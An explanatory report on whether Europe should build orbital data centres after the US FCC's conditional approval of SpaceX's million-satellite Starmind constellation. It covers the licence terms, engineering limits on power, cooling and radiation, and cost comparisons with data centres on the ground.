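# Should Europe build data centres in space? The debate after the US approval of SpaceX's Starmind

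## What did the US approve, and why is Europe discussing it?

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, whose main purpose is computing for users, many of them on Earth. Solar panels power its chips, radiators shed waste heat as infrared radiation, and laser or radio links carry data up and results down. The attraction is that a satellite in the right orbit gets near-constant sunlight, while data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) on the ground compete for electricity, land and cooling water.

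On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite radio, authorized SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, to deploy up to one million such satellites. SpaceX calls the planned constellation Starmind. On 2 December Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, and Thales Alenia Space, a Franco-Italian satellite manufacturer, announced plans for a European computing infrastructure in orbit. The next day the broadcaster Euronews asked in a headline whether space is the next home for Europe's data centres.

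Whether Europe should build data centres in space depends partly on what SpaceX now has permission to do, which is much less than people might assume from the figure of one million.

### Computing in space for whom?

Satellites already do some computing, known as in-orbit processing or space edge computing. To reduce the load on its link to the ground, a satellite that photographs the sea can search its own images for ships and send down a short list of positions instead of gigabytes of images. An orbital data centre, by contrast, mostly processes data sent up from the ground. For example, a user in Lyon sends a question, a satellite runs the AI model, and the answer comes back down. The computer is in space because power is available there.

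In-orbit processing and orbital data centres need different evidence. In-orbit processing is economical once a modest chip saves enough transmission. An orbital data centre is economical only if hardware launched by rocket can do the work of a data centre on the ground at a price customers will accept. People on both sides of the debate conflate the two. A supporter can cite chips aboard observation satellites as if they proved that a large AI cluster would work in orbit, and an opponent can cite Starmind's million satellites as an objection to a project with a handful of processors.

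Common definitions do little to stop this. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* describes orbital data centres as a network of satellites in low orbit with hardware that can store and process data for AI. A small fleet of camera satellites with AI chips would fit that description. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, compares them with data centres on Earth by function. This is the better test because it depends on whom the machine serves.

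Sources also differ on what counts as a data centre. In the headline *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026), each satellite is a data centre. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote of a million "orbital compute modules" that together create data centres in space. Carr's wording is closer to the planned design, because lasers are meant to link the satellites into one network.

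### The orbits and the regulator

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground. A satellite there circles the Earth in about 90 minutes to just over two hours, and signals reach it within milliseconds. Because it is so close, it stays over any one place for only minutes at a time. A continuous service therefore needs many satellites that can pass data to one another.

A sun-synchronous orbit runs nearly over the poles. The Earth is slightly wider at the equator, and the pull of that bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. With the right combination of height and tilt, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, or 360 degrees a year. This matches the Earth's movement round the Sun, so the orbit keeps a constant angle to the Sun in every season. In the dawn-dusk version, Smith explains, satellites cross the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening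 local time, so they stay above the line between day and night. Sunlight in these orbits is nearly continuous. Smith describes it as fully continuous, but at the heights in SpaceX's licence, a dawn-dusk satellite still passes through the Earth's shadow on each lap for some weeks of the year. Smith links the worry about collisions to the fact that every operator seeking constant sunlight wants this same narrow family of orbits.

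The FCC regulates satellites because they use radio. It assigns frequencies to commercial users so that their signals do not interfere with each other, and it sets deadlines so that nobody holds unused spectrum that others could use. Its authority covers US satellites and foreign ones that serve the US. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates launches.

The FCC changed its rules twice shortly before the Starmind decision. On 22 July the commissioners unanimously adopted a reform of satellite licensing. It includes "bright-line criteria" for deciding when an application serves the public interest, and a duty on operators to share data that help others track objects in space (FCC, 2026). It also created two licensing routes for satellites that move relative to the ground, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)*. The choice of route can affect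 whether an operator must post a bond, a sum it forfeits if it fails to build. In some proceedings the FCC weighs competing applications for spectrum together, in what it calls a processing round. Systems outside such a round no longer have to post a bond, according to Canales (2026) in *Starmind*. On 30 September the agency exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, as Jewett (2026) reported in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*.

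### The authorization of 25 November

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026. In the public notice that opened the case in February, the FCC (2026) quoted the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". On the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised to rank civilizations by their energy use, a level II civilization uses the full output of a star. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed on 16 March in response to critics, made a more practical case for the licence. It argued that demand for AI computing was surging and proposed to meet it with solar energy and "radiative cooling".

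The FCC's Space Bureau, the staff office that handles satellites, granted part of the application not quite ten months after it arrived and deferred the rest. The order is 14 pages long, according to Boucher's *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (2026). EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026) quotes the bureau's label for the decision, "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions".

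SpaceX may operate up to one million satellites in six shells (combinations of height and tilt) between 500 and 1,002 km. The February notice had described a system reaching up to 2,000 km, so the approved band is about a third as deep as the proposed one. Each satellite is 70 to 75 metres long, about the length of a jumbo jet, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Solar panels probably account for most of that length, judging by SpaceX's picture of the design, which Boucher reproduces and which shows big solar arrays and a central radiator.

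The approval allows only limited radio use. Satellites may send on 18.8–19.3 GHz and receive on 28.6–29.1 GHz. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that these bands are only for backup and emergency use, to read a satellite's condition, track it and send it commands. Customers' data is to travel mainly by laser. SpaceX must coordinate with present and future satellite operators in the same bands, cannot claim protection from their interference, and must stop transmitting immediately if it causes them documented harm.

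#### What must be in orbit, and when

SpaceX has to deploy only one satellite by November 2033, but press reports have been imprecise about this deadline. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* has "the first to deploy by 2033", and Newsweek wrote that SpaceX must start deploying by that November. Both are true, but a reader could take either to mean that a fleet must be on its way by then. Smith, CircleID and EconoTimes all give the same four dates. The pace in the right-hand column is calculated by division, assuming SpaceX only meets the minimum at each deadline.

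| Deadline | Satellites required | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | about 137 a day |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | about 365 a day |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | about 684 a day |

SpaceX can start sooner, but launching a million satellites evenly over the fourteen years from the approval to the last deadline would still mean about 195 a day. SpaceX took years to launch the more than 11,000 satellites that Newsweek says it now has in orbit. At 195 a day, launching that many would take about eight weeks.

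Newsweek also reported that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites. The order appears to require this, since it sets a 2040 milestone for the full constellation, but a milestone is a condition for keeping a licence and cannot force SpaceX to build. The authorization is for "up to one million" satellites, and with no bond at stake, SpaceX would not lose a deposit if it stopped at a thousand.

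The licence runs for 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happened on the last permitted day, the licence would run until late 2048. By 1 January and 1 July each year, the company must report how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has taken out of operation.

#### Dead satellites

The order's section on disposal may have the most practical effect. Canales reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for orbits below 600 km, and that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites higher than that. Below about 600 km, the thin atmosphere drags a dead satellite down within years, or decades at most, but at 1,000 km a satellite would stay up for centuries unless its operator brought it down.

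SpaceX had asked for an exemption to leave some dead satellites in high orbits, or send them into orbit around the Sun, instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. The FCC postponed that decision. On this account, most of the constellation still has no accepted disposal plan, and the natural place to start is the bottom of the permitted band. Boucher, writing for Canadian readers, concluded that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

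#### The objections

Kuiper Systems, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society formally asked the FCC to refuse the application, but it denied all three requests. Kuiper is the Amazon subsidiary behind Amazon Leo, a broadband constellation that competes with SpaceX's Starlink, and Viasat runs communications satellites. Between them, the three raised concerns about radio interference, crowding and collisions, debris, and damage to astronomy.

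The FCC's radio conditions partly addressed the complaint about interference. The agency ruled that any effects on the environment and astronomy lie outside its jurisdiction, and it carried out no environmental review. The astronomers called themselves "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that no other licensing agency can take these matters into account. Both sides may be right, since a radio regulator can have good legal grounds for not considering the night sky, even if this means the US approves a million satellites without anyone weighing their effect on it.

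The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on the safe and sustainable use of space, had asked in its public comments for a wider review. It wanted regulators to consider more frequent launches, large numbers of satellites burning up on reentry, and the combined effect of all the proposed constellations on dark skies. These effects extend beyond the US, so Europeans have a reason to care about the decision even if they never build a computing satellite.

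### What the approval does not give SpaceX

The licence comes with no money. The FCC said that the project could attract investment, which is a hope about private capital.

EconoTimes notes that the order does not establish that any Starmind satellite is operating. The FCC also said that it does not judge commercial viability. Via Satellite (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that SpaceX had warned investors its plans for AI computing in orbit are unproven and may never become commercially viable. Companies routinely put such warnings in share documents, so this is weak evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the plan. But anyone who cites the approval as proof that orbital data centres work is claiming more than either the regulator or the company has.

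Permission to operate satellites is also separate from permission to launch them. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX states a goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year and says this "will require thousands of launches per year". Canales counts about 145 launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared for Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is still testing, and concludes that the record supports a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. Canales discloses having previously worked at Viasat, one of the companies whose petition failed. That connection does not change the gap between 145 and "thousands", though approvals can grow over the seven years before the first deadline.

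An FCC licence has no force in other countries, so SpaceX would need the consent of the French or German authorities to operate radio ground stations for Starmind there. Refusing consent would not by itself stop Starmind from serving European customers. Lasers fall outside ordinary spectrum licensing, and a satellite can send its results to a ground station in Texas, from where they can reach a customer in Milan over the same cables that carry other American cloud services. Preventing Europeans from buying Starmind's computing would require a different sort of law.

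### The discussion in Europe

Szondy and CircleID both covered the approval on 26 November, treating Starmind as an American project that raised technical and regulatory questions. In the European trade press, the Dutch telecoms news service Telecompaper took the same line. Its article *SpaceX wins FCC approval for data centre constellation in space* reported the FCC's argument that the satellites would help meet demand for AI computing, along with Carr's remarks on American leadership.

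Those remarks partly explain Europe's interest. Carr presented Starmind and its competitors as a means to "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". Musk called Starmind a "great asset to America and the world". Newsweek described the decision as part of a contest between the US and China. Europe's only place in these accounts is as a possible customer, and it already buys much of its cloud computing from American companies. Smith counts five American firms among the nine on the Secure World Foundation's list of companies planning orbital data centres. They all need FCC approval, and so far only SpaceX has it. The agency is still reviewing other proposals, so more American approvals may follow.

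Cisco and Thales Alenia Space made their announcement on 2 December, seven days after the FCC's decision. The timing alone does not show that this was Europe's response, since large companies seldom agree on a joint project in a week. Thales Alenia Space had also already led ASCEND, the EU-funded feasibility study of European orbital data centres, which reported in June 2024, about nineteen months before SpaceX filed its application.

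Euronews published *Is space the next home for Europe's data centres?* (2026) on 3 December. The headline refers to data centres, but the summary describes something less specific, a computing infrastructure in orbit linked to networks on Earth, which the two companies want in full operation in the early 2030s. The other language editions also differ. The German, Italian, Portuguese and Hungarian versions refer to data centres in space, while the French, Spanish, Polish and Turkish versions refer to a computing infrastructure. A German reader could therefore think the companies had announced the same kind of thing as Starmind, while a French reader would not.

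Cisco and Thales Alenia Space aim to be fully operational in the early 2030s, and SpaceX needs only one satellite by November 2033 to keep its licence. The similar dates do not mean Europe is ahead, because SpaceX may launch years before the FCC's deadline, and the two companies set their own target and can move it.

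## How would a data centre in orbit work, and which parts are unproven?

Companies and universities have done every step of an orbital data centre's work in space, from generating power to sending results to the ground, but only on a small scale. Nobody has yet run a full rack of modern AI servers there.

Suppose an orbital system supplies 1 MW to its chips, which is small for AI. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation for its Memphis site, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. SpaceX says its first Starmind design, AI1, will supply an average of 120 kW for computing and a peak of 150 kW, so 1 MW would take eight or nine satellites. According to Notebookcheck, one AI1 is roughly equivalent to a modern server rack. SpaceX plans to launch the first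 in late 2027 with Nvidia hardware, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*.

### From sunlight to electricity

A square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives about 1,361 W of sunlight. Solar cells that are 20% efficient, the figure Forethought uses, turn 272 W of it into electricity. One megawatt therefore needs about 3,700 square metres of cells, or half a football pitch. Quartz (2026) reports 250 W per square metre for AI1's panels, so one megawatt would need 4,000 square metres of them.

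Solar cells also lose output as they age. Starlink satellites use ordinary silicon cells like those on roofs, and Forethought assumes that these lose 8% of their output a year in orbit, which leaves 66% after five years. It also assumes that they are without sunlight 5% of the time. On those assumptions, an operator would have to launch about 5,900 square metres of cells to get a steady 1 MW in the fifth year. Cells made for space last far longer (those on the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3 lost about 1.4% in eight years) but cost roughly a hundred times as much per watt. Forethought prefers the cheaper silicon cells because the chips will be out of date in five years.

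Power is the best-proven part of the design. A current Starlink satellite generates about 28 kW, according to an estimate in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for computing in orbit. AI1 needs about five times as much power, which is a big step for a mass-produced satellite but requires no new physics.

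Time in shadow matters more than the 5% suggests, because a satellite then runs on its battery. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured battery use on BUPT-1, a small Chinese research satellite. Several days of non-stop computing drained the battery by about 35% on average, past its design limit of 30%. Even increasing the average drain from 25% to 30% would shorten the battery's life by about a quarter. BUPT-1 regularly crosses the Earth's shadow, which a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit mostly avoids.

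### From computing to heat, and from heat to space

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so 1 MW of computing produces about 1 MW of heat. On the ground, air and water carry it away. Orbit has neither, and scientists and engineers raise this objection most often. The physics blog post *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (nanoscale views, 2026) points out that a vacuum is an excellent insulator, as in a thermos flask. taranis.ie's *datacenters in space are a terrible horrible no good idea* explains that powerful chips would need pumped liquid to carry their heat to large radiators. In Germany, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Rechenzentren im All* (2026) reported the day after the US approval that scientists consider SpaceX's plan a "gefährliche Fantasie" (dangerous fantasy).

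SpaceX replies on its website that "heat radiates freely into the vacuum of space". It says its satellites use about a tenth as much power for cooling as data centres on the ground, because they don't need chillers, cooling towers or fans. A radiator does need very little electricity, but it sheds heat slowly for its size. The dispute is therefore about how large and heavy the radiators must be, which can be estimated.

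To radiate 1 MW of heat at 27 °C (300 K), a data centre needs about 1,200 square metres of two-sided panel, a third of the area of the solar cells. This follows from the law for radiated heat, P = εσAT⁴, where P is the power in watts, A the radiating area in square metres, T the temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is the heat a surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature. At an emissivity of 0.9, each face radiates 413 W per square metre, so both faces together radiate about 830 W per square metre of panel.

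A real radiator also absorbs sunlight and heat from the Earth. Forethought subtracts this absorbed energy for a white-painted panel, and the areas below follow from its figures.

| Radiator temperature | Net heat shed per square metre of panel | Panel area for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 633 W | 1,580 m² |
| 40 °C | 866 W | 1,155 m² |
| 80 °C | 1,485 W | 673 m² |
| 150 °C | 3,208 W | 312 m² |

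Forethought's calculation relies on two slightly inaccurate assumptions. The first is that white paint reflects the Earth's infrared radiation as well as it reflects sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this raises the radiator area at 20 °C to about 1,700 square metres. The second is that one face is always in full sun, but an operator in a dawn-dusk orbit could avoid most of that sunlight by holding the radiator edge-on to the Sun. Neither correction changes the overall conclusion.

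#### How hot can the radiator be?

Because the heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. Musk has suggested raising chip temperatures by 20% in kelvin to halve the radiator's mass, and the arithmetic is right, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. In *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Pan (2026) objects that this would make chips 50 to 70 °C hotter, which today's chips would not survive. Leakage currents and error rates rise exponentially as a chip warms. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, because modern chips slow themselves down at about 85 °C and have to be warmer than the liquid that cools them.

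AI1 is close to that ceiling. TechSpot reports up to 110 square metres of fold-out liquid radiators, with spare pumps and shielding against micrometeoroids. At the average load of 120 kW, each square metre has to shed about 1,090 W. On Forethought's assumptions, that requires a radiator temperature of about 56 °C. At the 150 kW peak it would be about 73 °C, tolerable for short bursts at most. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that Musk has since raised the peak to 250 kW to fit a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, though SpaceX's website still gives 150 kW. The rack would draw about two-thirds of the higher peak on average, which would heat the same radiators to about 82 °C. A 250 kW peak would therefore imply that either the radiators have grown or SpaceX expects chips that can stand more heat.

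#### How heavy is it?

SpaceX promises 70 kW per tonne of satellite, so a 1 MW satellite would weigh about 14 tonnes. The International Space Station's radiators, a 1990s design, shed about 13 W of heat per kilogram. With that design, the radiators alone would weigh 77 tonnes at 1 MW. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite radiators imply about 90 W per kilogram, or 11 tonnes. Forethought's designs would shed 175 to 360 W per kilogram, or 3 to 6 tonnes, but nobody has flown anything like them.

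SpaceX's figure looks ambitious compared with these. Forethought estimates that solar panels of the kind designed for the next generation of Starlink satellites would weigh about 11 tonnes for 1 MW of output when new. That leaves about 3 tonnes of SpaceX's figure for the radiators, chips, lasers and frame combined. SpaceX must be counting on much lighter panels, and probably on lighter radiators than anyone has flown.

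Musk has responded to doubters by saying that an AI satellite is mostly solar cells and a radiator, plus some laser links, the Miami Herald reported. SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl similarly told TechSpot that AI1 is simpler than a Starlink satellite because it needs no large antennas. That is fair for the radio equipment, but a Starlink satellite does not have to cool a server rack. Forethought warns that dense computing needs new ways of distributing power and moving heat.

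#### Cooling tests in orbit

Results from orbit so far come from small satellites with little room for radiators. Google launched a prototype for Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. Beals (2026) announced the first AI response from one of the company's data-centre chips, or TPUs, in orbit in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. The satellite carries four TPUs and generates at most 1 kW. Heat and power limits allow it to run for only about 20 minutes at a time, according to *太空里也能跑AI？* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only one of the four TPUs can run at once, according to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026).

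BUPT-1 had similar trouble. Li and colleagues ran one AI accelerator at full load for about nine hours before the satellite's surface reached its limit of 30 °C. With two accelerators running side by side, the surface reached that limit in about 40 minutes, and both were off within two hours. These results do not prove that cooling fails, because neither satellite tests the large liquid radiators that SpaceX plans. They do mean that continuous, data-centre-class computing in orbit has not yet been demonstrated.

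### Radiation

Outside the atmosphere, fast particles cause electric charge to build up in a chip's insulating layers over the years until circuits fail. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* raises both problems as objections and notes that the most advanced chips have features only a few dozen silicon atoms across.

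Google's researchers tested a Trillium TPU, one of the company's AI chips, for radiation tolerance in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while it ran memory tests, calculations and an AI model. They expect a satellite in their chosen orbit, with shielding equal to 10 mm of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year life. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but nothing failed permanently up to 15,000 rad.

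Bit errors were more frequent. The chip produced a wrong result without warning, about once per 17 rad, or about nine times a year in orbit. If a 1 MW system runs a thousand chips, it would have roughly one of these silent errors an hour. Memory errors that the built-in correction could not repair occurred about once per 44 rad, or three to four times a year per chip. Forethought expects only 0.01 to 0.1 such errors a year for a comparable Nvidia chip. The chips differ, but a gap of 30 times or more suggests that nobody yet knows the rate well.

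The radiation dose depends heavily on altitude. Forethought estimates it at 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year at 800 km, behind the same shielding. Within one or two years, a chip like Google's would reach the dose at which its memory began to behave irregularly, and errors would occur about 7 to 13 times as often. Most Starmind satellites are to fly between 600 and about 1,000 km. Notebookcheck reports an altitude of about 600 km for AI1, so the first satellites would avoid the problem, but the encouraging tests do not cover the upper part of the constellation. Thicker shielding would help but add weight.

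Li and colleagues flew two Raspberry Pi boards and two AI accelerators in orbit at about 490 km, all without special protection. Over several months, they saw no radiation errors, but overheating stopped tasks twice. They conclude that heat and power are more immediate limits than radiation. However, four small devices are a limited sample, and silent errors are easy to miss.

### Chips that nobody can replace

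On the ground, technicians routinely replace failed chips. Forethought cites a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. From Meta's experience, it estimates a loss of about 9% of chips a year, which in orbit would leave 62% of the computing capacity after five years. That rate may be too low. The 419 failures work out at about 17% a year, so Forethought must be excluding many of them, perhaps because a restart or a new cable would fix them. Operators could restart a chip in orbit, but they couldn't replace a cable. If all the failures were permanent, only about 39% of the capacity would be left after five years.

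Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the simplest remedy is to launch spare chips from the start. The operator can also accept the gradual loss of chips and launch new satellites. The ageing solar cells then matter less, because the power supply and the number of working chips shrink at a similar pace, and the operator can leave out some of the extra 2,000 square metres of panels. Forethought mentions this possibility but did not model it. Nobody has measured the real failure rate of AI chips in orbit, where there is no dust or humidity but plenty of radiation, and a few test satellites are not enough to establish it.

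### Getting questions up and answers down

Text takes up little capacity. An answer of a thousand words is about 6 kilobytes, so a laser link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) could carry two million of them every second. Starlink's lasers already work at about that speed over up to 5,400 km. SpaceX plans to send AI1's results by laser to Starlink satellites, which would relay them to the ground.

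Sending a laser beam straight to the ground is harder, because turbulent air distorts it and the satellite moves fast. Google's researchers cite a record of 200 Gbps, set by NASA's TBIRD mission in 2023. They would use radio for a pilot project.

The delay is modest, but it can exceed the few milliseconds that Forethought gives for low orbits. At midday around the equinox, satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are at least about 5,000 km from Lyon, which adds about 17 milliseconds each way. A high-speed trader would notice that, but chatbot users would not. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a system, not yet built, in which satellites spread around the globe serve nearby users and pass heavier work to clusters in the dawn-dusk orbit.

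Operators also have to send up new software and models. The uplink to BUPT-2, a sister satellite of BUPT-1, is so slow that sending one complete image-recognition package would take about two weeks of passes. Li and colleagues instead sent only the parts that had changed, which cut transmission time by 57% on average. That works for small updates, but a new large language model runs to many gigabytes, so an orbital data centre needs a far faster uplink than research satellites have.

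### Why is training harder than answering questions?

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to answer requests. Each request is independent and many models fit within one rack, so a single satellite can do the work alone. If a particle flips a bit, it usually spoils one answer at most. Philip Johnston, head of the American start-up Starcloud, told McKinsey in *The case for data centers in space* that orbit would suit almost all inference except work that needs extremely short delays.

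Training a large model, by contrast, splits the data across thousands of chips, which must combine their corrections to the model after every step before any of them can continue. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 16 terabits of corrections to share. One exchange would take 160 seconds over a 100 Gbps link, or 1.6 seconds at the 10 terabits per second (Tbps) that Google's researchers consider necessary for each link. A training run needs a very large number of exchanges. An undetected error can also spread to every copy of the model, and one failed chip can hold up all the others. Google's researchers say their error rate is probably acceptable for inference, but leave open whether it is acceptable for training.

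Today's commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 Gbps, at best a hundredth of what Google wants. Google proposes flying the satellites much closer together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the light received falls with the square of the distance. At short range, enough arrives to use the fast equipment found in ground data centres. In the illustrative design, 81 satellites would fly within a kilometre of a central point, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The team calculated that such a formation would need only modest corrections to hold its shape. It also sent 800 Gbps in each direction across a short gap on a laboratory bench. No one has flown such a large, tight formation of satellites, let alone one with links that fast.

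Starcloud wants to avoid the problem by docking computing modules of about 40 MW each to a shared structure, so that cables can connect them. Robots or astronauts would have to assemble it, and nobody has tried this for a data centre. 新智元 reports that Starcloud has already trained an AI model in orbit, but this was nanoGPT, a very small model trained on Shakespeare's works. The training ran on a single Nvidia chip, so it involved no links between satellites.

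Inference is also difficult when power or cooling is not continuous, because shutdowns can interrupt requests. On the BUPT satellites, a model that answers questions about images heated its processor from 45 °C to the shutdown limit of 55 °C in 48 seconds, while some requests about video needed several minutes. With ordinary software, the satellite lost all progress at each shutdown and never finished a request. Li and colleagues wrote a program that saves intermediate results, and most requests then finished, including one that was interrupted by two shutdowns.

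## Would computing in orbit be cheaper for Europe than computing on the ground?

At today's prices, computing in orbit would be much more expensive. Estimates that include all costs, including chips, put it at roughly three to four times the cost of the same computing on the ground in 2026. Forecasts for the 2030s range from about 20% cheaper than the ground to at least 50% more expensive. The outcome for Europe depends on launch prices, how cheaply manufacturers can mass-produce the satellites, and how long a European data centre has to wait for a grid connection.

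### The cost of one kilowatt for one year

The simplest comparison takes one kilowatt of chips, measured by the electricity they draw, and works out what it costs to run them for a year. In orbit:

cost = (L × m + S + K) ÷ T + O

L is the launch price per kilogram, m the satellite's mass per kilowatt, S the price of the satellite without its chips, K the price of the chips, T the life of the hardware in years and O the yearly running costs. On the ground:

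cost = F ÷ T_F + K ÷ T + 8,760 × u × p + O

Here F is the price of the building, land, cooling and grid connection, and T_F is how long they last. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is the electricity the whole site uses for each unit that reaches the chips, and p is the price of a kilowatt-hour.

The example below assumes a satellite with a mass of 20 kg per kilowatt, close to that of a current Starlink satellite, and a life of five years. Without chips, the satellite costs $13,000 per kilowatt, which is Deutsche Bank's forecast for SpaceX's AI1 in 2029, according to 龙 in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The bank expects a general-purpose satellite to cost about $50,000 per kilowatt in 2027, so the $13,000 assumption favours orbit. Chips cost $25,600 per kilowatt both in orbit and on the ground, as Forethought assumes, and last five years.

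On the ground, the facility costs $12,500 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, and the site uses 1.35 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the chips. These figures come from *To Boldly Go*, a cost study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). Staff, maintenance and taxes add $300 a year, in line with the cost breakdown in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). The example uses the same $300 for orbit and leaves out interest, spare satellites and ground stations, all of which would add more to the cost of computing in orbit than on the ground.

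| Case | Launch | Satellite or facility | Electricity | Chips | Running costs | Total per kW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit, launch at $1,500/kg | $6,000 | $2,600 | – | $5,120 | $300 | $14,020 |
| Orbit, launch at $200/kg | $800 | $2,600 | – | $5,120 | $300 | $8,820 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $200 | $2,600 | – | $5,120 | $300 | $8,220 |
| Ground, power at 10 cents/kWh | – | $833 | $1,183 | $5,120 | $300 | $7,436 |
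| Ground, power at 20 cents/kWh | – | $833 | $2,365 | $5,120 | $300 | $8,618 |

If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, computing in orbit is more expensive than computing on the ground even with free launches, because the satellite alone costs more per year than the ground facility and its electricity together. At 20 cents, the break-even launch price is about $150 per kilogram, and at 25 cents it is about $300. Doubling the satellite's mass per kilowatt halves both break-even prices.

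The cost of building satellites matters as much as the cost of launching them. If a satellite cost $5,000 per kilowatt instead of $13,000, computing in orbit would break even with computing on the ground at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, even if electricity on the ground cost only 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What did Google calculate?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared only two of these items, the cost of launching a satellite and the cost of electricity for a data centre on the ground. They multiplied a satellite's mass by the launch price per kilogram, then divided by its power and its lifetime in years. At $3,600 per kilogram, their figure for Falcon 9, launching a Starlink v2 mini costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, it costs $810, and launching other satellites with less power for their mass costs up to $7,500. That range overlaps with the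 $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year that US data centres spend on electricity.

The overlap is only a partial comparison, because a data centre's electricity bill pays for the electricity itself, while the launch bill pays only to transport the equipment that generates it. The solar panels, radiators and frame cost extra. In the example above, launch at $200 per kilogram adds $800 a year and the satellite adds $2,600. The Google team also left out the cost of buildings on the ground, which makes computing there look cheaper, and stressed that it was not offering a full economic study.

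The $200 figure is a projection. SpaceX's launch price has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. If that continues, the price would reach $200 around 2035, after another 370,000 tonnes. That would take about 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year, more than US authorities have approved or cleared so far. With 72% less mass launched, the price would be about $300. The team acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the starting point it chose, the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket.

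SpaceX also pays less for a launch than its customers do. The Google team estimates that Starship could cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram if each part flies ten times, but that customers might pay nearly $250 if the company keeps its highest estimated profit margin. A European operator would pay the higher price unless Europe had a comparable rocket. In the worked example, the difference is $760 per kilowatt per year, about a tenth of the total cost of computing on the ground. Orbital computing could therefore become profitable for SpaceX years before it does for a European company that buys SpaceX launches.

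### Why do the estimates disagree?

Forethought estimated that one gigawatt of computing for five years would cost $37.6 billion on the grid, and $48.2 billion, $35.0 billion or $30.3 billion in orbit, depending on the launch price. *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group article, compared costs over 20 years. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports that Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found in a recent paper that computing in orbit would still cost 19–29% more than on the ground with launch at $100 per kilogram.

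| Estimate | Launch price per kg | Cost of orbit relative to ground, chips included |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | about $1,400–1,800 | 3.6 times |
| Elbert and colleagues, today | about $1,500 | 2.5–3 times |
| Deutsche Bank, 2027 | $1,429 | 3.3 times |
| Elbert and colleagues, in five to ten years | about $500 | 1.5–1.8 times |
| Deutsche Bank, 2029 | $398 | 1.1 times |
| Forethought, conservative | $250 | 1.3 times |
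| Deutsche Bank, 2032 | $170 | 0.8 times |
| Turyshev, reported by Tomaswick | $100 | 1.2–1.3 times |
| Forethought, median | $100 | 0.9 times |
| Forethought, optimistic | $50 | 0.8 times |

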